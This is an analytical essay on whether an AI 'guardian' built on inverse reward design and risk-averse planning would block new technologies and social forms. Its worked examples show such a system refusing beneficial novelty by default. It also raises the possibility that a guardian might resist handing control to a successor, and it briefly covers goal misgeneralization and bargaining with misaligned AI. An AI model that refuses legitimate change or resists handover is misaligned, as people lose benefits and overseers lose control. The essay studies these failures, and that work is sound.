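# Would a Cautious AI Guardian Treat New Technologies and Social Forms as Dangerous?

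## What a cautious guardian is and what has to be judged

Some researchers want to make AI agents safer by having them avoid situations unlike those their training covered. The usual example is a robot that encounters lava. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a target and expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass lawns. She scores the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass, but her scoring doesn't cover lava because she never thought of it. A robot that follows the scoring literally may drive into lava. The alternative design accounts for the fact that Alice considered only dirt and grass, so the robot doesn't treat her scoring as a guide to lava and goes around it.

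This caution is plainly better behaviour for a robot, but it is less clear what it would do in a more powerful system. Suppose an AI system built on this principle had authority over a civilization, and people then invented a medicine unlike any earlier one, or began to live in a form of family or state that was absent from the system's training. Like the lava, these things would be new to the system. Would it refuse them for that reason alone?

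### The basic terms, with a car on snow

The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a more everyday example, in which a car's designer thinks only of clean roads and the car then drives too fast on snow. This example is enough to explain all the basic terms.

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or course of events, and the agent picks its actions to make that number large. The number is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state, and each weight can be positive or negative. For the car, the features might be minutes on the road, distance to the vehicle in front, and speed over snow. The function that the designer writes down is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designer actually wants, which nobody has written down.

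More careful writing would narrow the gap between the two, but probably not close it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write out exactly. They apply this both to rewards that a programmer codes by hand and to rewards that a developer fits to people's choices between pairs of outputs, a common method for training language models. They then prove, under conditions they set out, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy for good outcomes tends to bring about a catastrophe, and that the designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to prevent it. In their model, an agent with the wrong goal does little harm if it is incompetent, and becomes dangerous as it becomes more capable. Real systems may not meet the paper's conditions, but the result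 shows why anyone would want an agent that does not assume its proxy is accurate.

A more careful agent keeps several candidates for the true reward, called reward hypotheses, each of which is a set of weights on the features. Suppose the car has three. The first gives speed over snow a weight of zero, as the proxy does, the second gives it a large negative weight, and the third gives it a positive one (perhaps the designer wanted the car to get off the snow as fast as possible). On clean roads this feature is always zero, so all three hypotheses produce the same driving, and training provides no reason to drop any of them. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the hypotheses after training. Here, the relative probabilities of the three are the same as they were at the start. The car is "unsure" of its reward only in the sense that its program stores several candidates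 without singling one out.

When winter comes, the car meets conditions unlike those of its training, which is called distribution shift. A state that shows the difference is a novel state. Snow is novel because it brings a feature that was absent from training. Black ice is novel in a less obvious way, because it looks dry but is slippery. On every training road, surfaces that looked dry also gave good grip, so the car cannot tell from its training whether the look or the grip mattered to the designer. In both cases, hypotheses that implied the same actions all summer now imply different ones. Risk-averse planning, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the phrase, means choosing a plan that does tolerably well even under the unfavourable hypotheses, which here means slowing down or staying in the garage.

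The car slows because its training contained no snow, not because it learned that snow is dangerous. It could also slow on a heated road with better grip than any in its training set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own robot may likewise avoid a pot of gold along with the lava. The worry about guardians begins here, because the agent's doubt depends on whether a thing is new to it, which is a separate question from whether the thing does harm.

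### Two things that go by the name of risk aversion

The phrase "risk-averse AI" now has a second use, which readers who have followed recent discussion on internet forums will probably have in mind. That discussion followed *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper recommends training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is a fallback for the case where an AI system ends up with goals its developers never intended. Its purpose is to make that system prefer working for a modest wage to rebelling, which has little to do with novelty.

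If a system with unintended goals sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values resources in proportion to their amount, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. But if the system strongly prefers sure payoffs and sees a 51% chance that humans will honour their offer, about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, is enough in Forethought's worked example.

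Whether training can instil such a preference is a separate matter, and the early evidence is mixed. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously between gambles with low stakes and then gave it gambles with astronomically high ones. The untrained model chose the safe option, cooperation, 2% of the time. Their best methods raised this to around 70%, which is a large change and, as Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude, still too inconsistent for a failsafe. (They too face a distribution shift, since nobody can train a model on real gambles for the universe.)

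An agent that is risk-averse in Forethought's sense may have no doubt about what it wants, but it dislikes gambles that are unlikely to succeed. The cautious car, by contrast, may know exactly what will happen if it keeps its speed on the snow but doubt whether the designer would want that. It can therefore reject an outcome it is certain of. It can also accept a gamble. If every one of its reward hypotheses valued money in proportion to the amount, its planning rule would choose a 50% chance of $100, worth $50 on average, over a certain $40, because all the hypotheses would rank the gamble higher.

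More risk aversion in the second sense also doesn't make a system more cautious in the ordinary sense. Forethought points out that a system with too much of it would rather steal $10 it was nearly certain to get than wait for a larger wage that might not arrive.

The economic term "ambiguity aversion" comes closer to describing the car's condition. It means a preference for known odds over unknown ones, as when people would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on an urn with a hundred balls in an unknown mix. The parallel is imperfect because the car lacks information about an outcome's value, not its odds. Uncertainty about value is the kind that matters for new technologies and new ways of living, and from here on "risk-averse" means averse to that uncertainty.

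### What makes an AI system a guardian

A guardian is an AI system with standing authority to permit, block or undo large changes in the world, meaning that it does not need a new grant of authority for each case. A system whose refusal keeps a new drug off every market is a guardian, but a program that only advises a ministry on new drugs is not, however much weight its advice carries.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a guardian somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while humanity worked out what sort of future it wanted. Its built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out the rest of its task. Goertzel would limit the guardian by strongly inhibiting it from actions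 that a large majority of people would oppose, keeping it open to the suggestion that it had misread its own goals, and having it hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. One of his premises was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel gave his nanny a fixed list of goals and an instruction to be open-minded about what the list means. He did not give it a range of reward hypotheses or a rule for planning against the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that approach, which they tested with a simulated robot on a grid. The cautious guardian combines the authority of Goertzel's nanny with their way of handling doubt. This combination is reasonable because, if a proxy reward is more dangerous the more competent the agent pursuing it, a system with worldwide powers should be among the last to take one literally.

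Of the restraints on the guardian, Goertzel relies most on the handover after 200 years, which may be the one that fits a cautious guardian worst. Handing a planet over to a more intelligent successor would be unprecedented, so it would count as a novel state for any guardian trained on the world before it. Whether the guardian would resist the handover depends on its design, so a designer cannot assume that an expiry date will limit what is lost through caution.

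### Why the size of the mistake changes

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes exploration paralysis, in which an overly cautious robot keeps circling and replanning inside the area it has mapped and never enters unmapped ground, even though its goal lies there. The robot wastes time and energy and fails to help. The paper notes that hesitation is sensible when the unknown region holds credible threats or when the robot lacks the information to proceed safely, but is a fault when the robot merely overvalues what it knows. The same distinction applies to guardians, but the consequences differ because the owner of a paralysed robot can pick it up and move it into the unmapped area.

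A guardian's caution also restricts other people, whereas the lava-avoiding robot restricts only its own path. Marklund and colleagues can therefore treat inaction as harmless in their example of a coding agent for an energy grid, where the utility keeps whatever value its human-run practices already gave it if the agent does nothing. A guardian that withholds permission also preserves the status quo, but it does so by stopping people from acting, such as by preventing someone from using a medicine they have ready.

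Human institutions make such mistakes all the time, and they correct them mostly because they have rivals. If one country's regulator refuses a good drug, another country approves it, and the results eventually embarrass the first regulator into changing its mind. A guardian might have no rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an arrangement a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his definition, which describes a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a world government with no competing states might keep its constitution for an extremely long time, because AI supporters would make it much easier to solve the problem regimes have always had with keeping their supporters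 loyal. These arguments are about possible futures, and no such case has been observed. They do show that the usual remedy for an over-cautious authority could be missing when that authority is strongest.

The outcome to fear is permanent stagnation, in which a civilization survives but never achieves most of what it could have, technically or morally. A ten-year delay doesn't qualify, nor does giving up one dangerous line of research while flourishing otherwise. Moral progress matters as much to this definition as technical progress, because some of the largest improvements in human life have been changes in whose interests count and who gets to make decisions.

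History gives a rough idea of the good and bad changes a guardian would have to tell apart. For a guardian whose training ended in 1750, novel states would have included Edward Jenner's cowpox vaccine of 1796, the 1893 national election in which New Zealand's women voted, nerve gas, and the hydrogen bomb. If it had refused all four, it would have spared the world two terrible weapons but also blocked vaccination against smallpox and kept women from voting in national elections. It would have been working as designed.

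Blocking is part of a guardian's job, so showing that it blocks some new things settles little. The question is whether it resists them by default, meaning it would refuse something just for being unprecedented, even when nobody has any evidence of harm.

An assessor has to begin with what the guardian's training leaves it unsure of, then examine the rule it follows when unsure and the baseline it compares every alternative with. Next, the assessor considers how pessimistic the designers have made the guardian and how it treats novelty that other people create. Tests can then check whether it rejects good novelty along with bad, and the designers can look for ways to let it approve new things. Finally, the assessor has to weigh the harm of blocking progress against the harm of allowing a catastrophe.

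## Working out what the guardian's training leaves it unsure of

The car in the snow kept three reward hypotheses because it could not tell them apart on clean roads. Inverse reward design (IRD), a method proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns this idea into a calculation. It takes the proxy reward, the training environment and a range of candidate rewards, and gives each candidate a probability. An assessor who can follow the calculation can predict which new things a guardian will be unsure about and which it will confidently misjudge.

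### How the agent infers what the designer wanted

IRD starts from the assumption that designers are more likely to write a proxy the better an agent following it behaves in training, judged by the designer's true reward. This implies nothing about how well the proxy works outside training.

Write w for a candidate set of true weights, v for the proxy that the designer wrote, and φ(v) for the average amount of each feature that the agent collects in training when it follows v. Multiplying each weight by the amount of its feature and adding up the results gives w·φ(v), which is the true value of that behaviour if w is right. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write the proxy v is then

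P(v | w) = exp(k w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

The number k is designer reliability. At k = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and as k grows she comes closer to always picking the best one. Z(w), the normalizing constant, is the sum of exp(k w·φ(u)) over every proxy u that she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(k w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

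Here P(w) is the prior, the probability the agent gives to w before it learns anything from the proxy. The left-hand side is the posterior.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice. In a simplified version, there are two flights, a nonstop for $7 and one with a layover for $6. Alice can write a proxy that counts only the price, which books the $6 flight, or one that also penalises layovers, which books the $7 flight. She writes the one with the penalty. If she doesn't mind layovers, the $7 and $6 flights are worth −7 and −6 to her, and with k = 1 she had a 27% chance of writing that proxy. If she would pay $5 to avoid a layover, they are worth −7 and −11, and the chance was 98%. An agent that initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely would now give about 79% to the one on which she dislikes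 layovers, or 89% with k = 2.

Without the normalizing constant Z(w), the inference would go wrong. A hypothesis that added 100 to the value of every flight would make any proxy's behaviour look very good, and the agent would favour that hypothesis for no good reason. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the bonus, because the bonus raises the score of every alternative proxy too.

Unfortunately Z(w) is very hard to compute, since the agent has to work out how it would behave under every possible proxy, and each of those is a planning problem in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One is to sample a limited number N of proxies u₁ to u_N, plan for each, and add up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w in the sum as well:

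Z(w) ≈ exp(k w·φ(w)) + exp(k w·φ(u₁)) + … + exp(k w·φ(u_N))

The other approximation comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations by assuming that a person's chance of taking a path rises exponentially with the path's reward. Z(w) then becomes the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all paths ξ through the training environment, raised to the power k. The agent updates as if it had watched k demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces, with a larger k when it takes the designer to be more reliable.

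### Why training says nothing about an unseen feature

Now let feature j be something that the training environment doesn't contain, such as lava. Whatever proxy the agent follows in training, it collects none of j, so φⱼ(u) = 0 for every u. The weight wⱼ appears in the formula only when multiplied by one of these zeros, both above the line and inside Z(w). P(v | w) therefore has the same value whatever wⱼ is, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior on it as it was:

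P(wⱼ | v, the other weights) = P(wⱼ | the other weights)

If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on wⱼ equals the prior under both approximations of Z(w). Mindermann and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, which builds on IRD.

A large k, meaning a reliable designer, sharpens what the agent infers about the features it has seen but not about the others. More training of the same kind doesn't help either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) extends the formula to several training environments by adding up the true value of the agent's behaviour across them, but lava adds zero to that sum in every environment that has none. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and treats her choices as independent once the true reward is fixed. This assumption simplifies the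 mathematics but is doubtful for a guardian, whose designers may all share the blind spots of their time.

"Absent" has to mean absent from the training environment, not just from the path the agent took. If the training map had a patch of lava in one corner, some proxies would have sent the robot into it, and the fact that the designer wrote none of those is evidence about lava. So the agent can learn something from what its designers could have had but turned down, though it may not learn much. In the full version of the flight example, overnight flights were on sale during training, but Alice's assistant never wrongly picked one, and she forgot to penalise them. The assistant can infer from her finished proxy that the nonstop flight was the best one available, but it can infer very little about whether she would accept an overnight flight to save money.

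A guardian can't learn how much its designers value a feature that stays at the same level throughout training, just as it can't for a feature that is always missing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount to a feature throughout training leaves the posterior unchanged. Much of human life is constant in this way, including the fact that everyone dies and that everyone has had a mother. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post about extending rewards beyond training, gives a legal example. An agent learns its task under a fixed body of law and later becomes powerful enough to change the law. Its training can't have shown whether its designers valued those particular laws or would have been as happy with others.

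### The prior decides how bad a new thing can look

The guardian's assumptions about an unseen feature therefore come from whoever wrote the prior. Mindermann and colleagues let weights range from −9 to 9 with equal probability. That choice is reasonable for an experiment but has no deeper justification. Their agent plans with the average weight, so it counts an unseen feature as zero, while an agent that plans for the worst would count it as −9.

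Suppose such a guardian considers a new drug. Its known effects, such as lower fevers and fewer deaths, are worth +6 compared with leaving things as they are, and it also brings one unit of an unseen feature. If the floor on that feature's value is −9, the worst case is −3 and the guardian refuses the drug. If the floor is −5, the worst case is +1 and the guardian allows the drug, even though it has the same information about the drug in both cases.

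Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated ground robot in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. A human drove the robot around an area with asphalt and grass but no mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt. The robot then had to cross ground that included mud. Each terrain could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. An even spread over those four numbers averages −0.5, so mud counted as slightly bad before the robot had learned anything. If the range had run from −1 to 2, mud would have started out as slightly good.

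After training, mud's weight was −0.69 under an almost uniform prior and −1.25 under a prior that ranked the terrains. Both versions learned from the same drives, so the difference came from the prior. Ellis and colleagues also programmed the robot to assign the lowest allowed weight, −2, to any terrain it was too uncertain about. Under the almost uniform prior, its uncertainty about mud and grass was just below the threshold. They report that a slightly stricter threshold would have given both terrains a weight of −2.

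Their robot benefited from its caution. A robot using a standard method, which doesn't track uncertainty, left mud at its starting value of zero, so it preferred mud to grass and spent 90% of one test in it. The cautious versions avoided mud altogether in two of the three tests, though in one of these their route was more than 60% longer. The detour was worth taking only if mud is bad, which Ellis and colleagues assumed.

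Without a prior, there may be no limit to how bad the guardian's worst case for something new can be. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) plan for the worst case among all rewards that have a set correlation with the proxy in the situations a reference policy reaches. The correlation requirement doesn't constrain rewards in other situations, and they point out that the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Their guarantee of a minimum improvement over the reference policy covers only policies that stay within the situations it reaches. A guardian that applied this literally would refuse anything unprecedented, however large its known benefits.

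Designers can also choose a prior that links the weights to each other. If the weight of a new substance depends on the weights of similar older ones, what the guardian learns about the older ones will shift its view of the new one. The designers still have to decide which things are alike, and that judgement comes from outside the training.

### When features that always went together come apart

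Like the car on black ice, a guardian can also be unsure about features that it has seen many times. Suppose that two features, a and b, had equal values in everything that could happen in training. Their joint contribution to the reward was always

wₐφₐ + w_bφ_b = (wₐ + w_b)φₐ

so the formula contains only the sum of the two weights. The guardian can learn the sum very precisely and still have learned nothing about how it divides.

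In nearly all of human experience, a living person has had a living human body. Suppose the guardian has learned that the weights on two features, "a person is alive" (wₐ) and "a biological body is alive", add up to 4. The weights could be 4 and 0, or 0 and 4, or 9 and −5. Someone now offers to continue a dying patient's mind on a computer. Nobody knows whether this can be done, but suppose it can and the guardian is sure of it. The result has only the first feature, so its value is wₐ. If each weight can lie between −9 and 9, then wₐ can be anything from −5 to 9. Widening the range to between −20 and 20 would lower the minimum for wₐ to −16, while a prior that ruled out negative weights on either feature would confine wₐ to between 0 and 4.

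The guardian would be less unsure if its training included modern hospitals. A ventilator can keep a body going after the brain has died, and doctors in many countries treat such a patient as dead. If the designers saw such patients and wrote a proxy that placed little value on keeping their bodies going, that is evidence that w_b is close to zero, and therefore that wₐ is close to 4. So a case where one part of a bundle is present without the other can inform the guardian about the opposite case, which it has never met.

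The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of change "model splintering". In AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes it as the breakdown of the features or concepts that a goal is built on, and compares it to physicists giving up the ether and having to carry their older results over into a new framework. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness, a word that covers a feeling, smiles, brain chemicals and answers to surveys, all in a living being with a continuous identity. People with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. The post also points out that if an AI system decides that people with severe memory loss are not "truly" happy, it is free to sacrifice their happiness to its other goals.

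Systems that keep no explicit hypotheses have the same gap in their training and may fill it by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead, because the coin was usually there in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity and includes a general result that training under this condition can produce an agent with the wrong goal. This can happen even when training includes cases that separate the two goals, if those cases are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse can do nearly as well on average by heading for the corner as by heading for the cheese, provided that few layouts put the cheese elsewhere. Such an agent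 is in one respect worse than a hesitant IRD agent, because it has settled on one interpretation of its goal and has no uncertainty for anyone to detect.

New social forms often separate features that used to occur together, because people tend to make them out of parts that already exist. The guardian whose training ended in 1750 had features for almost everything in New Zealand's 1893 election, including women and voting, but having a vote no longer went with being a man. Marriage once tied together a household, a religious rite, children and the transfer of property. Civil ceremonies, divorce and contraception have since separated most of these from each other. Contraception is a technology, and many inventions matter to society mainly because they separate things that used to go together.

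### What the Lavaland experiment tested

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on Lavaland, a simulated grid version of their lava example. The experiment is old and small, but it covered both features unseen in training and features that occurred together in training but not in testing. Ellis and colleagues took their idea of risk aversion from it. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

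The experiment had four versions. In one, the robot had a built-in lava feature, which stayed at zero throughout training. In another, it had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The other two versions were meant to be more realistic. The robot had no lava feature, only 50 measurements of each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer had in mind a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and nothing for lava. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to the raw measurements of 1,000 sample squares. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached her rewards to the labels.

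Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the IRD robot touched lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that followed the proxy literally, both with the lava feature and with the two sensors. They show the results in bar charts and don't give the figures in the text. The pattern was much the same with raw measurements, but every method did markedly worse with classifier labels. A classifier with only the labels dirt, grass and target has to give lava one of the three, and sometimes it picks target. Any later step that uses only the label then can't detect that the square is unusual.

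The experiment counted avoidance as success, which made sense when lava was the only new thing on the map. A robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar square would have scored perfectly. The test maps had no new terrain that was good for the robot, so the experiment didn't measure what a robot loses by being cautious.

### The choice of features decides what counts as new

The classifier's problem would be worse in a guardian, because what the guardian treats as unfamiliar depends so heavily on how finely its features divide the world. Tabun, the first nerve gas, came out of a German search for better insecticides in the 1930s. A guardian with a feature for "kills insects" and none for effects on people would have treated it as another insecticide. A guardian that ran exactly the same inference but had a feature for every molecular structure would find each new painkiller as unprecedented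 as tabun.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD can't work well unless the prior includes something reasonably close to the true reward. Their example is a Lavaland robot that records each square only as amounts of red, green and blue. In their drawings, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow light is an equal mix of red and green, so if the robot records these as pure colours, any linear reward gives lava the value of the target minus the value of grass. Every hypothesis on which the target is worth more than grass therefore gives lava a positive value. The robot has seen plenty of red in training, so it would not be unsure about lava and would drive into it.

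Mindermann and colleagues observed this kind of failure in simulation. Their true reward had hundreds of terms for combinations of features, but one version of the agent considered only rewards without such terms. Its uncertainty became low, yet it still chose poorly in new environments. So an assessor should not take a guardian's low uncertainty as a sign that it understands its designers.

Linear rewards handle combinations of features poorly. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI system that works as both a police officer and a social worker. Its training includes cases where it makes people happy and cases where it enforces the law, but none where it has to choose between them. A linear reward just adds the two weights, although people may well think that one consideration changes how much the other should count. Designers can add a feature for each pair, but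 then every pair missing from training becomes an unseen feature, and 100 features make 4,950 pairs. A guardian with linear rewards may therefore accept a new social arrangement without detecting that it is new, while one with pairwise features may find something unprecedented in almost every situation.

Whoever describes a case to the guardian also has some control over the features. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post on extending human values to new situations, discusses the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Its author gave Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, a version that described the chicken as a small pale fellow, gripped by the neck, whom Diogenes called too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was human and didn't raise the possibility that he was a chicken. One commenter replied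 that the onlookers could see the bird, while the model had only a few words of description. This is fair to the model, but a guardian will also depend on descriptions, some of them written by people who want a particular verdict. The post notes that a description can make a loving relationship sound like slavery or make slavery sound ideal.

### Questions for the designers

An assessor can put most of these matters to the designers before the guardian has any authority.

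- Which features never varied in training, and which always varied together? With linear rewards the designers can compute this. They take the feature totals for a large sample of possible training behaviours, subtract one behaviour's totals from all the others, and look for changes to the weights that leave the value of every difference the same. Training can't inform the guardian about any such change.
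- Are there historical cases in which an important bundle came apart, as with bodies on ventilators, and did the designers include them? Who chose the training cases, and would someone from another country or century have chosen differently?
- What features does the guardian record for specific new things, both good and bad? The assessor should try a dozen or more, each in several descriptions. If a nerve gas and a fertiliser come out the same, or one family comes out differently in two honest accounts, the inference will go wrong however well the designers have programmed it.
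- Who set the highest and lowest weights in the prior, and on what grounds? The designers should compare each weight's posterior with its prior and list those that training hardly moved. They should then widen the range for those weights tenfold and see which of the guardian's verdicts change.
- Can any of the reward hypotheses reproduce the designers' own judgements on hard cases that they kept out of training, including cases where two values conflict? If none can, the guardian's probabilities only rank wrong answers.

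## Choosing the rule for acting under doubt and the point of comparison

A guardian that is unsure about something new won't necessarily avoid it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points this out in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a forum post about another design for a cautious agent. Shah writes that when the IRD robot meets lava, it infers only that it should be uncertain about the reward there. The expected reward is still zero, so the robot won't go around the lava unless it also plans in a risk-averse way.

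A little algebra shows why. An agent that maximizes expected reward ranks each course of events by the average of w·φ over its reward hypotheses. The features φ are the same under every hypothesis, so this average is just w̄·φ, where w̄ is the average of the weights. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −9 or +9, its average is zero, and the robot treats lava exactly as it would if it knew that the designer didn't care about lava at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this rule for their robot because it ignores the very uncertainty that their inference produces. (The uncertainty would matter again if the robot could ask someone before it had to choose.)

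The average need not be zero. The ground robot that Ellis and colleagues built started with an average of −0.5 for mud, so it would have tended to avoid mud even under this rule. The guardian's first reaction to a new thing depends on the average of its prior if it maximizes expected reward, and on the low end of its prior if it plans for the worst case.

### One technology under five rules

Suppose the status quo is worth 10 under every reward hypothesis. A new technology has known effects that would raise this to 14, but also brings one unit of an unseen feature with weight w. The guardian considers it equally likely that w is −20, −5, 0, +5 or +20, so the world with the technology is worth −6, 9, 14, 19 or 34. The guardian's planning rule determines whether it allows the technology.

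| Rule | New technology | Status quo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 14 | 10 | Adopt |
| Worst case | −6 | 10 | Refuse |
| Mean of the worst 40% | 1.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| Mean minus c standard deviations | 14 − 13.04c | 10 | Refuse if c is above about 0.31 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 16 | 24 | Adopt |

Worst-case planning gives the simplest general condition, which is that the guardian refuses whenever the known gain, g, is smaller than the worst plausible loss from the unfamiliar part, L. Here g is 14 − 10 = 4 and L is 20, so it refuses. Because the condition doesn't depend on probabilities, the guardian would still refuse if the chance that w = −20 fell from one in five to one in a million, as long as it kept that hypothesis in its set.

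In practice, the guardian may not check every hypothesis. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* draws a sample of weights from its posterior and takes the worst case in that sample. A guardian that did this would adopt the new technology only if the sample contained neither −20 nor −5. This happens about 22% of the time with three draws and less than 1% with ten. A larger sample therefore makes the guardian more cautious, although its designers may think the sample size affects only computing time.

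Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that worst-case planning is too conservative. Their example is a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because the patch could potentially be lava. They would rather use the mean of the worst cases, which people in finance call conditional value at risk (CVaR), and blend it with the ordinary mean. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which adapts the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics, writes the quantity to maximize as

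λ · (expected value) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With the worst 40% as the bad cases, the technology scores 14λ + 1.5(1 − λ), and the guardian adopts it once λ is above 0.68.

That is already a long way towards ignoring risk, and 40% is a large share, since Brown and colleagues give the worst 10% or less as typical where risk matters. In the example, the worst 10% would include only the hypothesis with w = −20, and the score without blending would again be −6. To adopt the technology without blending, the guardian would have to average over more than the worst 83% of cases. So replacing worst-case planning with a milder rule may not change the guardian's decision.

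Brown and colleagues want the amount of caution to fit the application. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object in the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot that finds an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can be less cautious. This is sensible for machines with one job. But a guardian would have to judge both new pathogens and new wedding customs, and a value of λ suited to pathogens would probably be far too strict for wedding customs.

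### Penalties for spread, and regret

Another way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a penalty for disagreement among its hypotheses. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared this with worst-case planning on a simulated 12-by-12 grid. One planner took the worst case at each square over 10 or 100 sampled weights. The other took the average reward and subtracted its variance, multiplied by 1 or 100. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 lost the least reward and left the least uncertainty. In the environment he illustrates, the stricter version of each planner stayed near its starting square because moving brought much uncertainty and little gain.

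Variance is in squared units, so a coefficient that works on one grid is a poor guide to what will work on another. In the worked example the variance is 170, so a coefficient of 1 would give the technology a score of −156. The table uses the standard deviation, which at least scales with the rewards.

Variance penalties also count good surprises against a technology as much as bad ones. If the guardian subtracts 0.01 times the variance, the technology scores 14 − 1.7 = 12.3, and the guardian adopts it. Suppose the best value of w were +200 instead of +20, and the other four were unchanged. The average would rise to 50, but the variance would rise to 6,794, so the score would drop to about −18. The guardian would then refuse a technology that is better than the original under one hypothesis and no worse under the others.

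Liampas warns of a more dangerous case, in which the penalty for uncertainty is so large that the agent chooses a harmful action because its reward is certain. With a penalty of five standard deviations, the guardian would choose a certain −50 over the new technology, which scores about −51. A worst-case planner would avoid this mistake, because the new technology's worst outcome is −6, which is better than −50.

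Regret is how much worse the guardian does under a given hypothesis than it would have done with the best choice, so missed benefits count as losses. If the guardian adopts the technology and w is −20, it gets −6 when it could have had 10, a regret of 16. If it refuses and w is +20, it gets 10 when it could have had 34, a regret of 24. Under minimax regret, the guardian chooses the option whose largest regret is smaller, so it adopts the technology.

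If the prior extends equally far above and below zero, a guardian with this rule adopts anything with a positive known gain, because the largest regret is L − g from adopting (or zero, if g is larger than L) and L + g from refusing. But a designer who can imagine disasters more easily than benefits will write a prior that extends further down than up. If the lowest value of w were −40 and the highest still +20, the largest regret from adopting would be 36 and the guardian would refuse. A designer who switches to minimax regret therefore still needs to examine the prior.

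### Worst-case rules that nobody wrote down

A designer can adopt worst-case planning without intending to. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that can experiment usually inflates its estimates of poorly known options so that it will try them. An agent that has to learn from a fixed set of records instead subtracts a penalty that grows with its uncertainty, so it avoids poorly known options even if their true value is high.

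The optimistic agent would count the new technology as 34 and try it. Jiang and Xie explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) that experiments can have serious consequences when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, which is why researchers want agents that learn from existing records. The same is true of a guardian's experiments, so there are good reasons not to make it optimistic. But an agent that never tries poorly known options doesn't find out when it has underrated them.

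*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of this pessimism amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to every action missing from the records. This is harsher than the worst-case rule in the table, under which the guardian credited the technology's known effects and doubted only its unfamiliar feature. A guardian that gave the whole action the lowest possible reward would ignore the known effects too. However large the known benefits were, the technology could never outscore an alternative, because no alternative can score below the minimum.

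Some rules lie between expected value and the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that hold, roughly speaking, several probability distributions. Such an agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward across the distributions and chooses the policy for which this is highest. With only one distribution, this is the same as maximizing expected value. The paper applies the rule to doubt about how the environment works, but a designer could also use it for doubt about what people want. Suppose the guardian thinks that the probability of w = −20 might be 40% instead of 20%, with 15% for each of the other values. The technology's expected value is 14 with the original probabilities and 9 with the new ones. The guardian goes by the 9 and narrowly refuses.

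### Taking the worst case over a whole plan or at every step

Most changes happen in stages, so the designers of a worst-case guardian must also choose how it adds up value across them. The guardian can add up the value of all the stages under each hypothesis and take the lowest total. Or it can take the lowest value at each stage, possibly under a different hypothesis each time, and add those up.

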